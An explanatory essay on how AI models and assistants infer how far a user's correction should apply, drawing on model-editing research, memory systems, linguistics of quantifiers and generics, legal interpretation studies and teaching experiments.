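# How AI systems infer the intended scope of a user's correction

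## What is the scope of a correction?

A correction is something a user says in ordinary language to change how an AI system behaves, in response to something the system did. For example, a user might say that a reply is too formal, gets a date wrong, or misses the point. The scope of a correction is the set of situations in which the user wants it to change the system's behaviour. Users often don't state the scope, so the system has to infer it.

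Take a user who asks an assistant for an email to a client, reads the draft and answers: "Too long. Keep it short." The assistant should obviously shorten the draft. What it should do tomorrow is less obvious, because the user could have meant any of these:

- this draft and nothing else
- every email to this client
- every email to any client
- every email, whoever receives it
- every answer the assistant gives, on any subject

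Each item on the list includes the ones above it, but what users want often doesn't fit this order. The user may want short emails for anyone who reads mail on a phone, including this client and a few colleagues. Or the user may want short client emails except when there is a contract to explain. All of these readings require a shorter draft now, so the assistant learns almost nothing about which one is right if the user is happy with the second draft. A wrong guess will show only when a later request comes in.

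### In-scope, near-scope and out-of-scope

A situation *x* is in-scope if it belongs to *S(z)*, the scope of a correction *z*, and out-of-scope otherwise. Ideally, the system does what *z* asks in every in-scope situation and responds in all others exactly as it would have if the user had never said *z*. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) use nearly the same notation in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* and judge an edit to a model by both parts of this standard.

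The situation *x* has to include more than the words of the request. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, built 1,227 pairs of cases that have identical requests and differ only in their circumstances, such as who the recommendation is for or how much time or money is available. In one case of each pair a remembered preference should guide the answer, and in the other it should not. They study stored preferences, which are remembered statements of what a user likes or wants, whether or not they began as corrections, but the same point applies to corrections. For example, "Write to Dana about Thursday" is a different request if Dana is a client than if Dana is the user's sister.

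Some out-of-scope situations are much harder than others. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who wants the model to answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. A request to write a basic Queue class in Python is in-scope. A question about when the Haitian revolution began is out-of-scope, and an easy case. Harder examples are what good C++ libraries there are for trees, and whether Python or Julia is more popular for natural-language processing (NLP). The first is about programming, but in another language. The second mentions Python, but a code snippet alone would be a useless answer. Stephan and colleagues call such prompts near-scope because they resemble in-scope prompts, but the correction should not apply to them. Mitchell and colleagues call the same kind of case "hard out-of-scope".

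The Python user said where the correction applies, but the email user did not. Which cases are near-scope for "Keep it short" therefore depends on what the user meant. An email to a colleague is near-scope and should keep its usual length if the user meant client emails, but it is in-scope if the user meant all emails.

### The two errors and what they cost

Over-application, which Stephan and colleagues call overgeneralization, means applying a correction outside its scope. Under-application means failing to apply a correction inside its scope. Suppose the email user did mean only client emails. If the AI over-applies her correction, she might ask for handover notes for a new colleague a week later and get four lines. She then has to notice that something is missing, work out why, and ask again. If the AI under-applies it, the next client email might run to five paragraphs, and she has to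 repeat her complaint.

Most of the evidence on the harms of over-application comes from stored preferences and other remembered details, so it applies to corrections only by analogy. Lu and colleagues describe a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. In one version, the user's wristband has just enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, began its answer with "Skip the urn" and recommended putting off the coffee and going to another shop. The preference was still accurate, but following it left the user without a coffee. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companions, one participant complained that the companion treated them as "introverted" in every context, though they were sometimes outgoing. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software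 work with ChatGPT, disliked it when irrelevant information carried over into unrelated conversations. Some were comfortable with memory tied to the project but less comfortable with memory tied to the person.

The evidence for under-application includes studies of corrections themselves. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed nineteen users of a companion agent over time. Six said the agent took up their feedback, while nine described corrections that did not last, or gave up correcting it. One saw improvement only after they "correct[ed] it two or three times". When users give up, the system also loses the feedback it needs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found a similar problem among developers. It analysed 20,574 real sessions, identified breakdowns through developers' corrections and pushback, and found that such breakdowns persisted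 across neighbouring sessions in the same repository.

A system can under-apply a correction because it misjudged the scope, because it lost the correction, or because it had the correction and did not follow it. Only the first is a failure of scope inference. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks drawn from real corrections, with the target preference left out of the prompt. Agents that relied on Mem0, a system that stores past exchanges and retrieves the relevant ones, violated 57.5% of the applicable preference checks. Compliance was 55.0% when the researchers gave the agents their full list of rules and 54.0% when they gave only the relevant ones, so picking out the right rules for the agents made almost no difference. Often an agent had the correction, sometimes even repeated it in its plan, and then did not carry it out.

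Under-application is also easier for users to notice than over-application. A user who gets another long email recognises the problem and knows what to say, but one who gets a short answer to a question that deserved a long one may never learn that a remark about an email caused it. Counting complaints would therefore probably understate over-application. A model can trivially eliminate either error alone by applying every correction everywhere or never applying any. To account for this, Lu and colleagues take the rate at which a model uses a preference where it fits and subtract the rate at which it uses it where it does not, so both policies score zero.

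### Correcting a fact and correcting behaviour

Some corrections are about the world. Mitchell and colleagues use the example of teaching a model that the UK prime minister is Boris Johnson, as he was at the time. The answer to "Who is the UK PM?" has to change, and so do the answers to rephrasings of that question, to "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?", and to a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the office. What follows from the fact sets the scope, so nobody needs to ask the person who made the correction whether she wanted those other answers to change. Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose true label it affects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes "ripple effects" and gives an example of where they should stop. A new capital for France should not alter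 the population of Poland.

Working out what follows from a factual correction can still be hard, and sometimes there is no clear answer. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask where the UK prime minister would live if he no longer lived at 10 Downing Street. They use the question to show that even a simple update can leave several possible worlds open, with little reason to prefer one over another. They connect the problem to belief revision, the branch of philosophy that studies how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new, which has no generally accepted theory. The difficulty in these cases is a lack of knowledge about the world or of a way to weigh the possibilities, so two people with the same evidence and background beliefs ought to be able to agree.

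The words "Keep it short" don't determine whether the correction also applies to tomorrow's note to a colleague. Knowing more about emails can't settle it either, because the scope depends on what the user wanted. Two users can type the same correction under the same draft, want different things, and both be right. The user may not even have had a scope in mind. In that case, *S(z)* can only stand for what she would say about each situation if asked, and its boundaries may be vague.

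The two kinds can overlap. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference or constraint that the assistant should respect from then on. If a user says this in reply to a beef recipe, she is correcting the assistant by stating a fact about herself, and the assistant can infer a good deal from it about her own meals. Whether it should also affect what the assistant suggests when she cooks for guests depends again on what she wants.

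### Where a system keeps a correction, and when it decides

The simplest place to keep a correction is the current conversation. A language model works from the text of the conversation each time it composes a reply, so "Keep it short" remains available for every later turn but is gone when the user starts a new chat. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, an instruction given only in conversation can disappear even sooner, when the program compacts a long session to save space.

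A system can also write the correction into a memory, a file or database it reads in later conversations. Claude Code does this by default in local sessions, and one of the four kinds of note it saves records corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. A correction stored with a statement of when it applies is a standing rule.

The remaining place to store a correction is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Stephan and colleagues train corrections into the weights. The model then needs no reminder in its input, but the user has no written correction to find and delete, and how broadly the correction applies depends on how the training happened to generalize.

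Where a correction is stored limits where it can apply, but does not show which situations within that limit the user meant. Claude Code can make more use of location than most systems could. It keeps a separate automatic memory for each project, and users can write instructions for all their projects, for one project, or for files whose paths match a pattern. Code is organized into folders, so a folder can stand in for a scope. A correction about client emails may have no matching folder, and one about emails to people who read mail on their phones almost certainly has none.

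A system can decide the scope of a correction when it stores the correction or when a new request arrives. The memory system in *MindMemOS* (2026) decides at storage, sorting the corrections it detects into task-temporary ones, which it does not store as lasting memories, scenario-specific ones, which it stores with explicit conditions, and long-term ones. "Keep it short" could belong to any of the three. A system that decides when a request arrives checks the stored correction against the current situation. Mitchell and colleagues use a scope classifier for this, a separate trained component that estimates whether a stored correction applies to a new input. In model-judged scope, a general language model makes the decision by reading the correction and the situation.

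Each moment has information that the other lacks. When the user has just complained, the system can consult the draft, the details about the client and the rest of the exchange, but it doesn't know what later requests will be. When a later request arrives, the system knows what it has to decide about, but the original exchange may have shrunk to a note such as "prefers short answers". If that note omits the client email, the system can't recover that detail. It therefore makes sense to use both moments. The system that Zhou and colleagues built records a rule's scope, conditions and exceptions when it learns the rule, keeps the rule inactive if its scope is unresolved, and selects among the active rules again at the start of each user turn.

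### What lasting memory changes

When assistants forgot everything at the end of a chat, a user who got curt answers because the assistant had misjudged a correction could start afresh in the next chat. With lasting memory, the same misjudgement can shape answers for months. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the general argument that persistence turns passing problems into long-lived ones, and that cleaning up the current prompt does not help when the fault lies in what the system has stored. One of the six properties they list to examine in any stored item is its scope, meaning the user, task, tool, time or group for which it may be used. Time is easy to overlook, but one participant in *Before Bringing It Up* said "one week is enough" if the companion had to remember a passing mood.

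Lasting memory has also become common, including in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. AI systems increasingly save memories without being asked. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, it relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. The version that began rolling out in June 2026 builds its memory in the background from many conversations. Even before that release, users asked for few of the memories ChatGPT stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries and found that participants had initiated 4.1% of them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited the donated histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan up to February 2026, and found that more than 95% of entries were saved without an explicit command from the user. Both studies counted memories of every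 kind and did not isolate corrections.

In their work on health, Zaman and Hoque found that the memory condensed temporary remarks about symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits, without the setting in which the user had mentioned them. A correction like "Too long. Keep it short" could likewise be stored as a trait of the person who typed it. They also cite earlier research in which most users assumed that what they disclosed stayed inside the one chat. A user who believes this has no reason to add "just for this email", because as far as she knows, the remark can't affect anything else.

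## Why do the words of a correction leave its scope open?

People usually type a correction in a few seconds, in reaction to one piece of output. They aren't trying to write a rule, so they leave out most of what a rule would need.

### What a short correction leaves out

The most obvious thing a correction leaves out is which situations it applies to, as with "Keep it short". Suppose a student stuck on a statistics exercise gets the full solution and types "Don't give me the answer." She may mean this exercise, every exercise in the course, or anything she is trying to learn. Even if she means every exercise, she may still want the answer once she has finished and is checking her work.

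A correction can also leave open which feature of the output the user disliked. Suppose an assistant drafts a thank-you note to the user's colleague and the user replies, "This is too much." The note could be too long, too gushing, or too detailed about what the colleague did. A user who objects to the length may want shorter reports as well, while one who objects to the gushing doesn't mind a long technical report.

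A user halfway through a novel who says "No spoilers, please" doesn't say how long the request lasts. It could end when she finishes the book, or it could apply to every novel she asks about. If she meant only until she finishes, an assistant that still won't discuss the ending after that is over-applying the correction, even though the user and the book are the same.

When a team shares an assistant, it can be unclear whose requests a correction covers. For example, one member might type "Answer in Spanish" in the shared workspace. She could want Spanish in replies to her, in replies to the whole team, or in everything the assistant writes for them, including messages to customers. Her colleagues might reasonably object to anything beyond replies to her.

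Finally, users often don't give their reason for a correction. One user might type "Never use bullet points" because she pastes answers into a web form that garbles bullets, so she wants none in text meant for the form. Another might type it because his manager hates lists, so he wants none in documents his manager will see. A third might find bullets choppy and want none in anything she reads herself.

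Of the details a correction leaves out, the reason matters most because the assistant can usually infer the others from it. If the assistant knows about the form, it knows which answers are affected and what is wrong with them. It also knows that the correction can stop applying once someone fixes the form, and that colleagues who use the same form probably have the same problem.

### "Every" and "never"

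Even a correction like "Never use bullet points" can leave its scope open, because people seldom use words like "never" without limits. The philosophers Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó (2000) discuss the sentence "Every bottle is empty". Someone who says this probably means a limited set of bottles, such as those in the room or those she bought for the party, rather than every bottle in the universe. Context limits what a quantifier such as "every", "most" or "never" ranges over, which linguists call quantifier domain restriction.

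In *Quantifier Domain Selection and Pseudo-Scope* (1999), von Fintel restates an account from his 1994 dissertation, beginning with an example from Robert Stalnaker. Someone could know, for every person who ever lived and every moment, whether that person was having a good time. They still couldn't tell whether "Everybody is having a good time" was true without knowing when it was said and which people the speaker had in mind. Von Fintel represents the intended group as an unpronounced variable, *C*. "Every freshman is from out of state" then means that every freshman in *C* is from out of state, and the context might make *C* the students in one particular class. Stanley and Szabó attach the restriction to the noun instead of the quantifier, but the difference matters little here.

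"Never use bullet points" works the same way. It means that for every situation *x* in *C*, the answer to *x* should have no bullet points, where *C* is the scope of the correction, *S(z)*. The sentence has the same grammar and dictionary meaning whether *C* contains one web form or every conversation the user will ever have.

The limits listeners place on a word like "never" seem to be part of what the speaker asserts, not just a charitable reading of an exaggeration. Von Fintel argues for this with an example. Suppose someone says of an undergraduate class, "At least three women speak two Romance languages." If the sentence covers all women everywhere, it is obviously true and needs no charity. Yet a listener who knows that all the women in the class speak only one language will call it false, which suggests that the sentence is only about the class. If so, an assistant that drops bullet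 points everywhere is making quite an extreme guess about *C* rather than taking the safe, literal option.

Restrictions can also change quickly. They "come and go with the pragmatic wind", in David Lewis's words (quoted by von Fintel). Even one sentence can contain two different restrictions. A user who types "Never use bullet points, and always double-check the figures" may want the first half to apply only to her emails and the second half to everything.

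People seem to read formal rules in a similar way. In *Statutory Interpretation From the Outside*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022) tested which principles of legal interpretation match ordinary understanding by giving hypothetical rules to 4,500 people in the United States. They report a general tendency to read rules less than literally, and a possible new principle they call a "quantifier domain restriction canon".

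### No vehicles in the park

A person who hears that every bottle is empty can look around the room to see which bottles are meant. A correction is more like a law, because most of the situations it might cover haven't happened yet. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether the words of a rule can settle which cases it covers. In the best-known exchange, in 1958, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule that forbids vehicles in a public park.

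Hart accepted that the rule is unclear about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. But he held that its words have a core of settled meaning that covers an ordinary car, and that nobody needs to think about the rule's purpose to see this. Fuller answered with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some residents want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller thought it obvious that the rule doesn't forbid it. In his view, the car seems a plain case only because we have already assumed that the rule has a purpose such as keeping people safe.

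*An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) points out that Fuller thought finding a rule's purpose always involves a judgement about what is good. He didn't equate the purpose with whatever the rule-maker happened to want. A correction is different, because the purpose that matters is the user's own, even if she hates bullet points for a silly reason.

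A rule's wording can fail to match its purpose in two ways, which the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls overinclusion and underinclusion. A rule is overinclusive where its text forbids something harmless to its purpose, and underinclusive where its text permits something that defeats the purpose. These terms describe a rule's wording, while over-application and under-application describe how a system applies a correction. If the user's purpose sets the scope, a system that follows the text will over-apply the correction where the wording is overinclusive and under-apply it where the wording is underinclusive.

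### How people weigh text against purpose

Struchiner and colleagues tested the disagreement on people. In one study, 200 volunteers read about four rules, each with a stated purpose, and judged whether someone had broken them. The researchers varied whether the person's conduct went against the text, the purpose, both or neither. The table gives the results across all four rules, with the study's "no shoes" example. Participants did not see the bullet-point column, which is only an illustration.

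| Conduct goes against | "No shoes in the house", to keep the floor clean | "Never use bullet points", because a form garbles lists | Estimated chance of answering "rule broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Dirty boots | Bullets in text for the form | 93% |
| Text only (overinclusion) | Brand-new shoes | Bullets in a packing list to print | 62% |
| Purpose only (underinclusion) | Muddy bare feet | A numbered list in text for the form | 22% |
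| Neither | Clean bare feet | Plain prose | 4% |

Both the rule's text and its purpose affected the participants' judgments, and the text had more effect. But the 62% probably overstates how many people would want the rule followed in such a case, because the participants were judging whether a person had broken it. Someone can think that brand-new shoes break the householder's rule and still be sure that he wouldn't mind. An assistant has to work out what the author of the correction would want.

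Another of their studies suggests that people consider more than a rule's text and stated purpose. It asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant that bans dogs so that they don't bother customers. Ninety percent said a customer who carried a quiet dog in a purse had broken the rule, compared with 48% for a customer with a guide dog. Participants rated both animals as clearly dogs and about equally unlikely to bother anyone, so text and purpose don't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is common knowledge that bans on dogs usually make an exception for guide dogs, even though the restaurant owner never mentioned one. Users probably rely on unstated exceptions too. For example, few people who type "No spoilers" would think to add "unless I ask you directly how it ends".

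The preference for text also depended on what else participants were asked. In the last study, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame, participants rated violations of only the rule's text well above violations of only its purpose, 4.58 against 3.45. Without the question about blame, the ratings were 3.46 and 3.54, no real difference. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who could express their moral view separately took the question about the rule to be about its wording.

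Time also has an effect. Flanagan and colleagues (2023) made some people answer within four seconds and others wait fifteen. Those who waited gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose.

A much larger study also found that people tend to follow the letter of a rule over its spirit. Hannikainen (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, reports experiments with 5,794 participants in total and a survey across 15 countries. The preference varied a lot in strength between countries and was stronger among legal experts than laypeople. One scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), involved a law against driving with any trace of alcohol, passed to prevent accidents. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the text, while one who has taken ecstasy violates only the purpose. In a two-player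 game, people kept closer to the literal meaning when they had an incentive to agree with a partner they couldn't talk to.

The result from the game is a reason not to assume that the preference for literal wording also applies to corrections. Literal wording is useful when many people with different values have to reach the same reading without consulting each other. A user and her assistant can consult each other, and only her view counts. The case for literal wording is stronger when a whole team shares a correction, because colleagues who never saw the original complaint need to predict what the assistant will do.

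Language models also respond to both text and purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave 115 people and four models rule-breaking scenarios of this type. Text and purpose affected every model's judgements, even in new scenarios whose answers the models couldn't have memorized. For four more recent models, the median correlation with average human judgements was about 0.91 across different prompts and answer scales. But the scenarios spelled out the purpose of each rule, while an assistant that reads "Never use bullet points" has to guess it.

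### When the user never considered the situation

In most of the examples so far, the user had a scope in mind but didn't state it. Suppose the woman with the web form meant "in anything I paste into this form". If the assistant then avoids bullet points everywhere, it has made a factual mistake about what she meant. Better evidence, such as the cues people give when they correct something, could have prevented it.

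Suppose instead that she was thinking only of the garbled text on her screen. Six months later she asks for a packing list. She never decided whether her correction covered packing lists, so evidence about what she was thinking that day can't settle the question. In von Fintel's terms, the context did not fix *C* precisely enough to put the packing list inside or outside it. This must be common, since people put little thought into corrections. Many corrections probably have a few situations that the user clearly meant and a large number that she never considered. The assistant usually can't tell whether the user had a definite scope in mind.

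An assistant still has to choose one interpretation to write the packing list, and it could base that choice on the correction's wording, its purpose, or what the user would say if asked.

If the assistant follows the literal wording, it writes the packing list without bullets. This standard lets the user predict the result from what she typed. But "never" applies to some range of situations, and she didn't say which, so the wording gives a definite answer only if the assistant ignores how people normally use the word. The standard also gives the wrong result for a numbered list in the form, because the wording allows numbered lists but the form garbles them.

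The purpose gives better results in both cases, since it permits bullets in the packing list and rules out the numbered list. But the assistant has to know the purpose, and people can describe the same purpose more or less broadly. "So that the form doesn't garble my text" covers one website, while "so that I can paste text anywhere without fixing it" covers every place the user might paste text. Purposes also change. In *Purposes in law and in life*, Almeida, Knobe and colleagues ran four studies and found that people attribute purposes to rules by the same criteria they use for physical objects. They conclude that people take a law's purpose to be the practice it serves now, whatever lawmakers originally intended. If the same is true of corrections, a user who has come to enjoy plain prose might want the correction to continue long after someone has fixed the form.

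Setting the scope by what the user would say if asked fits best with the idea that the correction belongs to her. It can also take account of things that neither the wording nor the original purpose includes, such as her new taste for prose. But there may be no single answer she would give. In the experiments on rules, people's judgements shifted when they had to wait a few seconds or answer a second question alongside the first. Similarly, a user might say "no bullets, like I told you" if the assistant reminds her of the correction, but "that's fine" if it just shows her a neat bulleted list.

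I expect the three standards to agree in most everyday cases. Where they conflict, what she would say on reflection seems the best standard, because she can overrule both her wording and her old reasons. Unless the assistant asks her, it has to estimate that answer, and the purpose of the correction is often the best clue.

When the user hasn't decided the scope of a correction, it is also harder to measure whether a system got the scope right, because a test with one correct answer per situation assumes that the user had decided. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how open a rule is without this assumption in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They give a rule and a situation to several reasonable interpreters and calculate the entropy of their verdicts, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who give each verdict.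 For a panel of five answering a yes-or-no question, the entropy is zero if everyone agrees and about 0.97 bits if they split three to two, close to the maximum of one.

The panel consisted of five language models, which interpreted 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the situations. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average. They would over-apply users' corrections if they read them the same way, though these rules were general principles to begin with. Telling every model to use the same interpretive strategy often reduced the disagreement. Such agreement would be weak evidence of what a user meant by a correction, because five models told to read "never" narrowly can all agree on a scope that the user would reject.

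## How do people signal how far a correction reaches?

If a user responds to a long draft with "Emails should be short", it sounds like a rule for later emails, while "This email is too long" sounds like a complaint about that draft. Psychologists have studied this difference in wording closely, though mostly with statements about animals. They have also studied how children tie a rule to a place or a group, and AI researchers have looked at what people say when they correct a learner or a chatbot.

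### General and specific wording

"Emails should be short" is a generic, like "Tigers have stripes". It describes a whole category without a word like "all" or "most" to say how much of the category it covers. Children as young as four treat generics differently from specific statements. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) describes an experiment in which four-year-olds learned about invented animals called pagons. Some children heard that "pagons" are friendly and others that "these pagons" are. Although the children also met an unfriendly pagon, those who heard the generic expected a new one to be friendly 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who heard "these pagons".

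People are also more willing to accept a generic that has exceptions than a sentence with "all". In another experiment that Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues describe, adults accepted generics like "tigers have stripes" 99% of the time in a neutral context and 87% of the time after a reminder of exceptions such as albino tigers. For "all tigers have stripes", acceptance fell from 81% to 48%. So a user who says "Emails should be short" and then accepts one long email hasn't contradicted herself, and the assistant has little reason to drop the rule. But the assistant can't tell from the generic which emails are the exceptions.

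The best-known result on generics, reported by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman in 2010, is that people accept generics at lower percentages than they infer from them. Some participants were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of morseths, an invented animal, had silver fur, and were asked whether "morseths have silver fur" was true. Others read the generic and estimated the percentage. The first group accepted the generic at an average of 69.1%, while the second group's average estimate was 95.8%. Sentences with "most" showed no such gap.

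An average of 69.1% leaves room for many acceptances at low levels, because someone who accepted the sentence at all five levels would have averaged 50%. Some people did accept generics at 10%. If corrections work the same way, a user might say "Emails should be short" because of a few long drafts, and the assistant might then shorten nearly every email. The assistant would be over-applying the correction even though both it and the user were using the language normally.

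The asymmetry found with animals may not extend to corrections about emails, though. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) noted that little was known about whether it holds even for groups of people. Also, "Morseths have silver fur" is a description, while "Emails should be short" expresses what the user wants.

### What a generic means

Tessler and Goodman (2019) offer a formal account that helps explain the asymmetry. Let *x* be the share of the category that has the property. In their model, a generic is true if *x* is above some threshold *θ*, but the words don't say what the threshold is. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that the sentence is true for a given *x* is just *x*. A listener who hears the generic therefore multiplies the prior probability of each share by the share itself:

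*P*(*x* | generic) ∝ *x* · *P*(*x*)

Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that a user wants 20%, 60% or 100% of her emails kept short. After she says "Emails should be short", the three probabilities become 11%, 33% and 56%. If the assistant instead starts out thinking that she wants either none or all of her emails short, the correction rules out "none" and leaves only "all". An assistant that expects people's preferences to be all-or-nothing will therefore read almost any generic correction as a universal rule. How broadly a listener interprets a generic statement depends a great deal on what the listener already believed.

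*Generics and Alternatives* makes a proposal that it describes as very similar, but it adds a comparison with other categories. It measures how acceptable "*G*s are *f*" is by the difference

*P*(*f* | *G*) − *P*(*f* | alternatives to *G*)

Suppose a user wants 90% of her emails to be short but only 20% of everything else she asks for. "Emails should be short" then scores 0.7, the difference between the two rates. If she wants 90% of everything to be short, it scores zero. On this account, a user who names emails is also hinting that other kinds of writing are different, so an assistant that shortens her reports as well has probably over-applied the correction.

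However, the hint is less reliable when the user didn't choose the word carefully. Someone looking at a bad email may say "emails" just because an email is on the screen, without comparing emails to anything else.

### Other reasons for general wording

People also use generics for reasons that have little to do with how widely something applies, such as when they are teaching. *Storybooks aren't just for fun* (Nyhout and O'Neill, 2014) cites research in which both adults and five- to six-year-olds used more generics when speaking as teachers than as peers. Correcting an assistant is a bit like teaching, so users may slip into general wording even when they are thinking of one draft.

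Conversely, people often state general facts in specific words. Nyhout and O'Neill recorded 25 mothers looking at picture books with their toddlers. The mothers often pointed to one animal and said something true of its whole kind, such as "he says roar". In an earlier study that Nyhout and O'Neill cite, generics, which are statements explicitly about a kind, made up only 4.7% of what parents and toddlers said while sharing books. According to the theory of natural pedagogy, discussed in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* (Mattos and Hinzen, 2015), infants of about ten months take what an adult points out about an object as information about all objects of that kind. A user who says "This email is too long" may likewise be using one email to make a point about emails in general, so specific wording is weaker evidence of a narrow scope than it seems.

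People also use general wording because something bad happened. In the morseth study, some participants read that the silver fur was dangerous because it shed particles that lodged in people's lungs. They accepted the generic 68% of the time, compared with 55% for plain silver fur and 48% for curly fur. The difference was greatest when few morseths had the fur. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, also found an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments, but they think earlier work may have overestimated its size. A user whose assistant sent a client one wrong price might well say "Your quotes are wrong." She may want every quote checked from then on, but her generic wording is better evidence of how serious the error was for her than of how often it happens.

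Users can also generalize about the assistant instead of the task. In *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, a review of how people talk about social groups, Beukeboom (2025) separates generalizing across individuals from generalizing across situations and time. For the second, he uses a scale of four kinds of description: "A hits B", "A hurts B", "A hates B" and "A is aggressive". The first describes a single visible act, while the last describes a lasting trait and leaves out the situation. Similarly, a user can say "You wrote five paragraphs" or "You're long-winded", and the second sounds like a complaint about everything the assistant writes.

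But the choice between general and specific wording also depends on what the speaker already believed. Beukeboom reviews research showing that people describe behaviour more concretely when it goes against a stereotype. By analogy, two users who want the same change may word it differently. One who already thinks that chatbots waffle may say "You're long-winded" after one long draft, while one who has been happy so far may mention only its five paragraphs.

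Language models may read general statements more broadly than people do. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 runs each. Across all groups, conclusions in generic form ("statins reduce…") were rated 0.36 points higher than the same conclusions in the past tense. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher. For past-tense conclusions, these gaps were wider by 0.20 and 0.28 points, respectively.

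The past-tense result is the more worrying one for corrections, because a user who types "That email was too long" may be using the past tense to limit the complaint to that one email. Still, the two models date from 2025 and were judging medical and psychological findings. A model that overestimates how many patients a finding applies to won't necessarily overestimate how many emails a complaint applies to.

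### Rules that belong to a place or a group

Rakoczy and colleagues (2009) tested whether young children understand that a rule can hold in one place and not in another. At one location, people used familiar objects in the usual way. At another, the same objects had a special function in a game. Someone then used an object in the usual way at one of the two locations, which was a mistake only where the game was played. Three-year-olds protested only at the game's location, while two-year-olds did not reliably tell the two cases apart.

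The three-year-olds had an advantage over most assistants because they knew what people did with the objects both inside and outside the game. An assistant that has just received its first correction has seen only a case where the rule applies. It also has fewer visible boundaries to go by, since a game has its own table or mat, but a chat window looks the same whether the user is writing to a client or planning a holiday. A separate project or shared workspace is probably the closest equivalent to the children's second location.

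A rule can also cover only some people. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds objected when a member of their own group broke the rules of a game, but not when an outsider did. When someone caused harm, the children objected regardless of the person's group. So even small children use what a rule is about to judge whom it covers, and they apply conventions to fewer people than bans on harm.

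The same distinction could help with corrections. If a member of a team tells a shared assistant "Sign off with 'Cheers'", she is setting a convention, and it would be odd to impose it on her colleagues. If she says "Don't put customers' phone numbers in the summary", she probably wants that to hold for everyone who uses the assistant. But this extrapolates from small children's reactions to games. Users correct matters of style that are far more personal than the rules of a game, and neither experiment tested whether a person who states a rule means it to last.

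### Correcting a learner

Experiments in which one person teaches another more closely resemble the situation of a user and an assistant. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recruited 104 pairs of people online to play a game. In each of ten levels, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes, some of which added points and some of which subtracted points. Only the teacher could see the shapes' values. After each level, the teacher could send the learner any messages they liked.

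The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the teachers' messages into three forms. Teachers judged what the learner did (evaluations), said what it should have done (commands), or gave information about the shapes (descriptions). They tended to start with descriptions and move to evaluations as the learner improved. Some rounds contained more than one form, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

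| Form | Example | What the message is about | Share of rounds | Model's score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | "Not a good move" | Everything the learner just collected | 63% | 50.4 |
| Command | "Top left would have been better" | Everything in that corner | 6% | 31.7 |
| Description | "I think Yellow is bad" | The feature it names | 34% | 58.2 |

The last column comes from a computer model that learned from the teachers' messages. The model first estimates how positive or negative a message is, which gives a number *ζ*. It then works out which features the message is about and lists them in a vector *f*. If *w* holds the value that the teacher places on each feature, the model assumes that

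*ζ* ≈ *f* · *w*

and adjusts its estimate of *w* to fit. The score is the percentage of the maximum possible points that the model earned on 100 levels it hadn't been taught on, averaged over ten rounds of learning.

Descriptions carried over best to new levels. "Yellow is bad" changes the estimate for one feature, which has the same value in every level. "Not a good move" lowers the estimate for everything the learner collected, including shapes it was right to pick up. Commands carried over worst, probably because the objects in a place like the top left corner differ from level to level. Similarly, "This is too long for someone reading on a phone" gives an assistant something to look for in the next request. "No, bad" doesn't, and "Cut the third paragraph" may not help beyond that draft.

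The teachers' omissions were informative too. One version of the model assumed that teachers mention what matters, and lowered its estimate for any feature a message didn't mention. It also treated neutral messages such as "pink circles" as praise. With live teachers, it earned 42.8% of the possible points, compared with 34.7% for a version without these two assumptions and 44.3% for human learners, who, unlike the model, could see their score.

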